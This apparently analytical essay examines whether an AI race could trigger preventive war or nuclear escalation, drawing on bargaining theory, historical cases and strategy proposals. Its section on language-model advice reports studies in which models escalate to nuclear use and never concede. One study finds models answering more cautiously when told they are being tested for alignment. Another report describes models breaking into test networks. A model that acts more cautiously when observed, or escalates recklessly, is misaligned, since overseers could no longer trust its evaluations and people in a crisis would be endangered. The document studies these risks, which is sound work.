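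Suppose that two states compete over two periods, with a prize worth 1 in each. One is ahead today, but its rival is about to build an AI that will let it take the whole of the second prize. If they fight now, the winner keeps both prizes. The rival's chance of winning is p, and the war costs the declining state c, so the declining state expects 2(1 − p) − c from fighting. If it does not fight, the most the rival can give it is the whole of the first prize, followed by nothing. It therefore fights if

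2(1 − p) − c > 1

which simplifies to c < 1 − 2p. At p = 0.3 the threshold is 0.4, so the declining state attacks if war would cost it less than a fifth of everything at stake.

Both states would still prefer a deal to war. If each loses 0.2 by fighting, the declining state expects 1.2 from war and the rival 0.4. They would get 1.3 and 0.7 if the declining state received all of the first prize and 0.3 of the second. But the rival would have to hand over that 0.3 when nothing could force it to, and the declining state knows this.

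The declining state has a reason to fight only if it is the stronger one today, because at p = 0.5 the threshold falls to zero. The shift in power must also be large. If AI would let the rival take only a share s of the second prize, the threshold becomes s − 2p. At p = 0.3, a share of 70% lowers the threshold to 0.1, and at 60% or less the declining state has no reason to fight.

Powell reaches a more general result for a contest that continues indefinitely. Suppose that war destroys a fraction d of the prize and that the rival's chance of victory is about to rise by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, war follows when

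Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make preventive war worthwhile. If war would destroy half of it, preventive war is never worthwhile, because the rise, Δ, cannot exceed 1. The speed of the shift also matters, because the rising state can compensate its rival along the way if power shifts slowly, but not if the shift happens all at once.

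Nuclear weapons greatly raise the expected loss from an attack. In the two-period example, suppose the attacker would lose 0.2 from a conventional war and another 20 from nuclear retaliation, ten times the combined value of both prizes. If the chance of retaliation is q, the expected loss is 0.2 + 20q, which stays below 0.4 only if q is less than 1%.

But a government might fear something much worse than losing a prize. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If leaders think that living under the rival's rule would be as bad as a nuclear attack, and that this would happen whether they waited or fought and lost, they will accept far greater risks. In the table, p is 0.3 unless stated otherwise.

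| What the declining state expects if it waits | It attacks if war would cost less than | Chance of nuclear retaliation it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The rival takes 70% of the second prize | 0.1 | None, since even a conventional war costs too much |
| The rival takes all of the second prize | 0.4 | Up to 1% |
| The rival takes all of it, but is weaker today (p = 0.1) | 0.8 | Up to 3% |
| The rival takes all of it and rules the loser | 14.4 | Up to 71% |

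These numbers are invented, and no government can measure the real ones. But the jump from 1% to 71% comes entirely from what leaders believe would happen to their country if they waited.

Nuclear weapons also limit what a rival could take later. The analyst Sam Winter-Levy told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that, on the conventional view, contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves". A country that can still destroy its rival's cities need not surrender everything just because the rival has better AI. Its leaders would therefore have reason to fear complete domination only if they believed that AI would defeat their nuclear deterrent. Fearon, who worked out the theory, doubts that it would in a chapter of the Perry World House volume.

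### The RAND framework

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AGI. It leaves aside whether AGI is technically possible and analyses three scenarios in which pressure for preventive war might build. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables from RAND's version of the study.

The pressure for preventive war would be greatest if a state believed that a rival's AI would shift the balance of power decisively. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. The comparison is less frightening for a nuclear power, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons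 to deter the coalition. Clark adds that the danger falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, since a country that is behind can then expect to catch up. It could not expect this if AI rapidly improved itself.

Burdette and Demelash also consider how well different preventive strategies would work. To be worthwhile, an attack must at least gain useful time, even if it does not end the rival's programme. If the rival can rebuild within a year, the war only delays the threat by that long and probably makes the rival more determined.

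The drawbacks of each strategy include retaliation and the danger that a limited strike grows into a general war. Countries can influence these drawbacks in advance. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Clark describes this as increasing the drawbacks of an attack for the attacker. It would also make attacks less effective, which is probably the larger benefit.

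The last factor is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The conflict they expect might be an armed attack, or only excessive demands from a stronger rival. Britain did not start a preventive war when the United States overtook it as the leading industrial power in the late nineteenth century, partly because British leaders came to see war with the United States as unlikely. American and Chinese leaders have less reason to think war unlikely, so even a modest dialogue about AI could have some value if it makes conflict seem less certain.

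Burdette and Demelash argue that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. They still judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also draws on Fearon's theory, but sees a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. The two seem to disagree mostly about how sudden and complete the change in power would be, which the theory cannot settle.

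Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One reason may be that a state that already has AGI is unusually strong compared with its rivals. In the worked example, lowering p from 0.3 to 0.1 doubles the cost of war the state would accept. It would also know what AGI can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly would have to act on a forecast.

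This finding means that the winner of the race could be an aggressor. The US monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is an encouraging precedent, though. Some Americans urged a preventive war before the Soviet Union could build its own weapons, but the government did not attack, even though its position would never be as strong again.

According to Clark, the RAND analysis implies that leaders who understand how powerful AI could become are more likely to consider attacking, so warning them about AI may make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Keeping leaders uninformed would be a poor way to keep the peace, because if progress became rapid they would find out anyway and have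 to decide in a hurry.

### War in the "triple risk" argument

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI exposes the United States to three dangers: China might win, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discussed some of these issues earlier in *Against racing to AGI*, but Rendall and colleagues examine more closely how states behave when they fear decline.

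China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either attacking the other to stop an activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and say that a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently in an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating rate.

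The Cuban missile crisis shows that a nuclear power will sometimes run enormous risks over a change in the balance of power. President John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead of the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted, which left time for a deal. He had aerial photographs of the missile sites, he could demand the missiles' removal, and American forces could watch Soviet ships take them home. A government alarmed by a rival's AI might have nothing so definite to point to. That would make it harder to justify an attack, but also harder to agree on what would end the crisis.

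Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might make preventive war less likely by enabling countries to make binding commitments. If AI systems could somehow guarantee that the rising state would hand over its 0.3 of the second prize, the deal in the worked example would become possible. But both sides would have to trust the guarantee before the shift in power, when the technology would be new and one side would probably have built it.

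Rendall and colleagues also argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, China claims the island, and a conflict over it could draw in the United States. Such a war seems more plausible than an attack on a data centre in California, because the Chinese and US governments have prepared for a war over Taiwan for decades and could enter one for several reasons at once.

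Powell's theory helps explain why the chips matter. States sometimes bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as strategic territory. Conceding them weakens a state and invites further demands. Small shifts in power need not lead to war, but a concession that changes the balance in one large jump can. If advanced AI depends on Taiwanese chips, control of the island could cause such a jump.

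China might not gain much from capturing Taiwan's chip factories, which rely on foreign equipment and expertise and could stop working in a war. It could more easily deny the chips to the United States. American export controls may slow Chinese AI, but they also make this option more attractive, because a country that cannot buy the best chips loses less when their production stops. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That might make Taiwan slightly safer, although a Chinese decision about the island would depend on much more than chips.

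### Why governments might hold back

Leaders may not believe that AGI would be decisive. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, and might sometimes fail. In the worked example, a fall in the rival's expected share from 100% to 60% removes the reason for war. Uncertainty about winning also weakens the case for war. If a state has a 30% chance of losing, and defeat would bring the domination it fears, war makes sense only if it thinks waiting is more than 30% likely to bring the same result.

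Even leaders who believed that AI could give a rival a decisive advantage might not know when to act. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. A test score or a large new data centre would be weak evidence, and companies often do not know what a model can do until they have trained it. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the Spanish listing of a study of preventive action, finds that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The second effect seems stronger when the rival has nuclear weapons, because the attacker would risk immediate disaster to avoid a speculative one.

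Destroying the programme would also be difficult. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He is criticising mutual assured AI malfunction, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. His objection applies equally to a surprise attack. Air strikes would also leave the rival with its researchers and any copies of its models stored elsewhere. Cyberattacks would be less provocative, though Rendall and colleagues are unsure they would work.

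These obstacles would deter some countries more than others. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. In the worked example, an all-out attack by a much weaker country looks irrational, but sabotage is less risky than war and does not require the attacker to win a war.

Some American analysts want the government to study the option of attacking. CNAS recommends an exercise in which officials would consider what might lead the United States to block a Chinese AGI project and how it would do so. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the report as suggesting military strikes and says critics widely regard the idea as reckless. The exercise could instead make a strike less likely by showing officials how little it would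 achieve. Discussing strikes publicly is still risky, however. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that merely perceiving American AI as a severe threat may make adversaries more willing to take preventive action, and therefore want the United States to demonstrate restraint.

### China's bomb and the Osirak reactor

The United States faced a comparable decision when China was building its first atomic bomb. American officials discussed attacking the nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, and Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested a bomb the next month.

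Several of the RAND variables favoured restraint. Some officials had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power, because the United States would remain vastly stronger. An attack could have started a wider war in Asia. American knowledge of the programme was also incomplete, and analysts had wrongly expected China's first bomb to use plutonium rather than enriched uranium. The United States held back even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it would have much stronger reasons to hold back now that China has them. The main counterargument is that a leader might expect far more from AGI than anyone expected from China's first bomb.

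Israel made the opposite choice in 1981. On 7 June its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israeli leaders feared that a hostile government would use a nuclear weapon to destroy their country. The risk of attacking was low by comparison, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran. The target was also a single large building, and Israel knew when the reactor was due to start.

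After the attack destroyed its reactor, Iraq built a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which international inspectors uncovered after the 1991 war. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack increased Iraq's determination to get a bomb. Others think it usefully delayed Iraq's progress, and nobody can know how far Iraq would have got with the reactor intact. An attack on an AI programme could similarly turn a commercial project that outsiders can partly observe into a secret military one.

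The contrast between the two cases fits the theory well, though two cases cannot establish a general rule. Israel attacked a single, visible target whose owner could do little in return. A Chinese or American AI programme has many sites, and its owner could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iran sent swarms of drones against American data centres in the Gulf. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) describes this as a cruise missile attack,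 but its account of the destruction relies on Iran's claim.

In these attacks, Iran was retaliating against American assets within its reach, not trying to prevent a rival's AI programme from advancing. The war had already begun, the facilities provided general cloud computing, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building AGI. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether fear of AI could start a war.

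Drones put expensive Amazon facilities in Bahrain and the UAE out of service for months, so data centres are clearly vulnerable to attack. But Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). The attacks damaged particular buildings without disabling the company's whole network, which supports the argument for dispersed and redundant data centres. A large AI training run would be harder to move than ordinary cloud services because it needs many advanced chips in close communication, so a training site might be a more rewarding target.

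If American companies move some of their most important AI work to data centres in the Gulf, a rival that wanted to slow American AI could attack it there without striking American territory, and might reasonably expect a smaller risk of nuclear retaliation. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre complex that would use five gigawatts of electricity. Officials said that OpenAI would be its first tenant and planned to take a fifth of its capacity eventually, but OpenAI had not signed a lease by September 2026.

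## How military AI could make crises between nuclear powers harder to control

A false alarm, a misjudgement or a failure of control could lead two nuclear powers into war even if both wanted to contain the crisis, whereas a preventive war starts with a decision to attack. Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. AI could affect each of the five stages of a crisis: the warning of an attack, the assessment of each side's strength, the advice to leaders, their decision and the execution of their orders.

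### Why leaders might fire first

The leaders of a country with second-strike capability can wait when a warning is unclear. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described to Rodriguez three ways a rival could take that capability away. It could destroy all the country's nuclear weapons at once, disable the communications through which leaders would order retaliation, or build missile defences that stop whatever weapons survive an attack.

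Leaders who doubt that they could retaliate have a reason to fire early. Suppose that a nuclear war would cost a country F if it fired first and S if its rival did, and that its leaders put the probability of an imminent attack at r. Waiting then has an expected cost of rS, so firing first looks cheaper when

r > F/S

If both countries have secure forces, F and S are almost equal, because each can devastate the other whoever fires first. Firing first then makes sense only if an attack is almost certain. That threshold falls to a 50% chance of attack if leaders believe that firing first would halve their losses, and to 10% if they believe it would cut them by nine-tenths.

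These beliefs can affect a decision even if they are wrong. A leader who mistakenly thinks that the rival's AI has found the country's submarines will overestimate S. The rival may notice the alarm, raise its own estimate of r and come closer to firing too. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe the technology can do, even if they are wrong. Fearon's chapter treats mutual fear in an intense crisis as a more likely danger than a planned first strike. The formula leaves out much that restrains leaders, such as horror at killing millions of people on a guess, so it shows the direction of the pressure better than its size.

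### Warning

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than half as long. Within that time, officers must detect the launch, confirm that it is real and reach the leader. AI could combine satellite and radar data faster than people can, which would give the leader more time to decide. But armed forces might use the saved time to respond sooner, especially if they fear that AI has also made their rival's attacks faster.

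On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as launches. Better software might have avoided that error, but Petrov's reasoning depended on knowledge that did not come from the satellite data.

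Even when a warning system is very accurate, leaders cannot judge how seriously to take an alarm from its accuracy alone. Suppose a system detects every attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, about 99 alarms in 100 are false. If the chance rises to one in a thousand during a crisis, about 91% of alarms are real. How seriously leaders should take an alarm therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand, and fear or bad intelligence can make them overestimate that likelihood.

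Engineers would also find it hard to know whether a system is that accurate. One false alarm in 10,000 days is about one every 27 years, so they could not confirm the rate from a few years of use. They have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train an AI system on, and simulated attacks may differ from real ones in unnoticed ways. An officer with two minutes to respond may trust the system anyway, because there is no time to work out how it produced its result.

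### Assessment of hidden forces

Nuclear powers protect their second-strike capability mainly by hiding weapons on submarines and on launchers that move by road. Sam Winter-Levy has given a plausible account of how AI could find them. Machine learning could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, while underwater drones patrolled the oceans. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Images of Chinese launchers on parade in Beijing could help train a system to recognise them. Even an imperfect system could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search.

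Submarines are still very hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Navies can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. On land, crews can hide missile launchers under nets, build decoys and move at night or under cloud. Many of these countermeasures are cheap and do not require advanced AI.

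Fearon argues that countermeasures would probably defeat any attempt to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed at about the same time, and the attacker could not rehearse the operation against the real target. AI could improve simulations of the attack, but they would still rest on assumptions about things the attacker could not observe. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data well enough may be computationally intractable, even with quantum computers. Fearon also credits Andrew Lim with the idea that, if AI did make submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

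Better missile defences would face similar problems. An attacker can overwhelm them with decoys or with missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid them altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. A desperate government might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear war would then be among the five worst problems.

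Simple arithmetic supports Fearon's argument. An attack that destroyed 95% of 200 warheads would leave ten, enough to destroy several cities. The table shows other cases, assuming that each attempt to destroy or intercept a weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Attack on 200 warheads | Warheads that get through, on average | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
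| 95% chance of destroying each warhead | 10 | More than 99.99% |
| The same, with defences that stop 90% of the survivors | 1 | 63% |
| 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines carrying 20 warheads | 10 | 40% |
| 99.95% chance of destroying each warhead | 0.1 | 10% |

Grouping the warheads on submarines gives the attacker a 60% chance of complete success, but if the attack fails, the attacker faces retaliation with at least 20 warheads. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. In the earlier example of preventive war, a state that feared only the loss of a future prize would accept at most a 1% chance of nuclear retaliation, which rules out all four attacks. Leaders who feared living under their rival's rule would accept up to a 71% chance, which rules out only the first attack.

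The main weakness in Fearon's reply is that countermeasures take months or years. Winter-Levy warns that a country may be vulnerable in the meantime if AI improves faster than its armed forces can adapt. Other countries would see a rival building a vast network of ocean sensors, but it could improve its analysis of existing data without anyone noticing. Fearon also acknowledges that efforts to restore a threatened deterrent could bring new dangers. His argument is convincing about whether an attacker could be confident of success, but it is less reassuring for leaders who cannot see what their rival's AI can do and may assume the worst.

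AI could also make a country overconfident. Fearon, like Winter-Levy, thinks a weaker nuclear power can hold out against a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. An AI system that compared weapons, economies and computing power might correctly report that a country was far stronger than its rival, and the country's leaders might wrongly conclude that the rival would give way.

### Advice from language models

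Several experiments have put language models in charge of simulated crises. In an early one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations, with options ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at first, some of it sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear attacks were rare. All five models are now long out of date.

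Payne used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, against one another and against copies of themselves, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

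At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signals such as alerts. The table shows how often each model crossed three thresholds, but there were so few games that 7% represents a single case.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached full nuclear war |
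|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

After a nuclear signal, threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects.

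The game's rules make these results less alarming than they look. The side that escalates more on a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain wins the game. Mutual destruction occurs only if both sides choose full nuclear war on the same turn, so a side that chooses it alone can win, whereas a real country that launched such an attack could expect retaliation. Payne finds the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming", but a model that conceded while its opponent escalated would have lost territory.

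*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers about escalation. The share choosing either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

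These results differ from Payne's partly because they count individual answers rather than whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. An adviser that seldom recommends nuclear use could still be dangerous if leaders consulted it repeatedly during a long crisis.

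The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. Each answered every question five times, with the options in random order, and gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The models also chose nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time on average) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias.

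The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision about whether to attack a country that could not retaliate. When victory was already certain without an attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test of the same scenario, with the question in English, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly, so the results depend on that framing. They also don't test deterrence, because the target could not retaliate.

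### What the games show about real command systems

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a language model is more likely to influence a crisis by summarising intelligence or drafting options than by making that decision itself. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, which could make it behave differently from the models in these experiments. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately.

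The escalation rates are hard to interpret because the benchmark doesn't include how people respond under the same rules. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave a US–China crisis to language models and national security experts and found the models significantly more aggressive. Lamparth's study also used models from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

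The models' inconsistency is a more useful finding because it recurs in experiments with very different rules. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when an added sentence told the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Every model's average fell. Without that sentence, 17 models gave the most weight to the chance of success, whereas 12 gave the most weight to civilian deaths when it was included, mainly because the chance of success counted for less. An armed force could therefore test a model, find it cautious and then get bolder advice from it in a crisis.

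### Decision

Leaders usually choose among options that others have prepared. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended partly because the United States secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey, a kind of concession that Payne's models never chose. If an AI system drafted the options and left out concessions, a leader with plenty of time could ask for more, but one with only ten minutes might not notice that anything was missing. A human could therefore make every decision and still be choosing from a dangerously narrow list.

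Time pressure also tempts leaders to automate part of the decision in advance. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats can be more credible because they reduce human control. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed its leaders. Such a system can calm a crisis, because leaders who are confident of retaliation don't need to fire on an uncertain warning. But it can also turn a technical error into a nuclear attack, and AI would not remove that trade-off.

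### Execution and cyber intrusion

Armed forces do not always do what leaders order. In Payne's games, each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming a more extreme one by accident. Only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of games. GPT-5.2 twice reached full nuclear war this way, after choosing a less extreme action. Payne invented these probabilities, but a real government may also be unable to prove that it did not intend an attack.

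Cyberattacks make it even harder to know who did what. A country could try to disable its rival's nuclear communications, and AI is quickly getting better at breaking into networks. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model finished all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten attempts.

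By December, two OpenAI models could break into a much better protected simulated network with no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

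AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The network imitated an ordinary organisation's, whereas nuclear command systems are largely separate from the internet. Fearon recommends separating them more rigorously and protecting messages with encryption and printed tables of random codes. The results show that assumptions about which networks are safe can become outdated within months, but not that AI could stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

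An attacker could not fully test its malware against the real command system, or be sure how long any damage would last. Fearon adds that a country might not know whether its own systems had been compromised, and could not easily tell sabotage from an ordinary fault when something failed. If both sides had these doubts, they might be less willing to start a complex military operation. Fearon calls this a mild force for peace.

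The same doubts can have the opposite effect on a country that fears an attack. If its leaders suspect that hackers could block an order to retaliate, they have a reason to give the order early or to let local commanders act without one. They may also discover an intruder in their systems during a crisis and be unable to tell whether it is there to spy or to disable their weapons. Some protective measures are also risky. A country could stop hackers from diverting its missiles in flight by programming them before launch and cutting all later communication, but then nobody could correct or recall a missile after a mistake.

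### How AI could steady a crisis

Better information could prevent some of these mistakes. In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when governments might misjudge one another's abilities and intentions. AGI itself could help them predict events and avoid misunderstandings. More limited AI systems might already help by checking a missile warning against other evidence, much as Petrov did in his head. For example, they could check whether the rival's bombers and submarines were preparing for war.

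Kreps's argument applies best to information that both sides can trust. Competition gives governments a reason to hide what their AI can do, and hiding it would prolong the uncertainty that worries Kreps. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

Some information that reassures a government can also help it attack. A government that can see its rival's launchers in their garrisons has less reason to fear an imminent attack, but it also knows where to aim. AI that improves warning or finds weaknesses in a country's own command network is therefore likely to be more stabilising than AI that tracks a rival's submarines. However, governments cannot always separate warning from targeting, because the same analysis of satellite images can serve both.

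## What rival governments can do to lower the danger

Rival governments have four main ways to make these wars and accidents less likely. They can threaten to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, or promise not to use a lead in AI to destroy one another. They can also prepare to withstand an attack, or sign an agreement and check that everyone keeps it.

| Strategy | What it requires | How it should work | Where it is weakest |
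|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage | Good intelligence on the rival's projects and a way to stop them | Nobody tries for a decisive lead, because the attempt would fail | Nobody knows when to strike |
| Reassurance | Promises that the rival believes even though power is about to shift | A country that is behind has less reason to attack | The winner could break its word at little cost |
| Riding out the transition | Hardened infrastructure and defences against AI-enabled weapons | An attack would gain too little to be worthwhile | It does little to make AI development safer |
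| Verified agreement | Access to chips, data centres and training records | Each side holds back because it can see that the other does too | Hidden projects, and what happens if someone quits |

### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues named their strategy mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They expect any great power to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds, because the rival might use superintelligence to dominate everyone or might lose control of it. The sabotage could involve corrupting a training run, attacking the power supply or, as a last resort, bombing the data centre. If every government expects this, none gains by trying for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise governments to tell one another how they would respond to particular provocations, and to build large data centres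 far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

The strategy is attractive because it does not require rivals to trust each other. It also gives them a reason to stop a project that is merely careless, whereas most deterrence is aimed at hostile intentions.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM soon after its publication in 2025, and Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubt that either country could hit enough targets or recognise the right moment to attack, and they argue that a country could prevent an attack by sprinting to superintelligence before its rival reacted. They also expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

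One of these objections is strongest when a secret final push is short, and another when it is long. Suppose that a rival's spies have a 10% chance each month of noticing the push. A six-month push then has a 53% chance of escaping notice, so deterrence is weak. A three-year push has only about a 2% chance, but the rival sees three years of gradual progress with no clear moment to act. MAIM works best against pushes of intermediate length, which last long enough to be detected but still move suddenly enough to alarm the rival.

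Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to their critics that the prospect of superintelligence would tempt states into conflict whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a doctrine, and that it was therefore unfair to blame deterrence for the danger. They also rejected the main alternative, writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". As for the missing threshold, Hendrycks and colleagues had already proposed an "intelligence recursion", in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI.

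The first reply is a fair defence of MAIM as a prediction but not as advice, because a government can expect sabotage and still try to make it rarer. The proposed threshold is better than none, but companies automate their research gradually, and an outsider would struggle to tell when AI had taken over the work.

Mazarr's best objection is that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could profit from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first and sometimes doing so.

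The clearest precedent for sabotage short of war is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of them, but Iran replaced them and went on to build a larger programme. For months, Iran's engineers apparently did not know that they were under attack, and that secrecy kept the operation from starting a war. Covert sabotage might delay a rival's programme, but it seems a poor deterrent, because a government that mistakes sabotage for a technical fault does not learn to stop.

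### Reassurance

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the ability. They call such use "trampling". Under this strategy of restraint, the United States could still develop AI as fast as it liked and benefit from it. It would give up only an option that it may never want to use, in return for a lower risk of attack. Patell and Guest point out that the United States sometimes made a similar choice in the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

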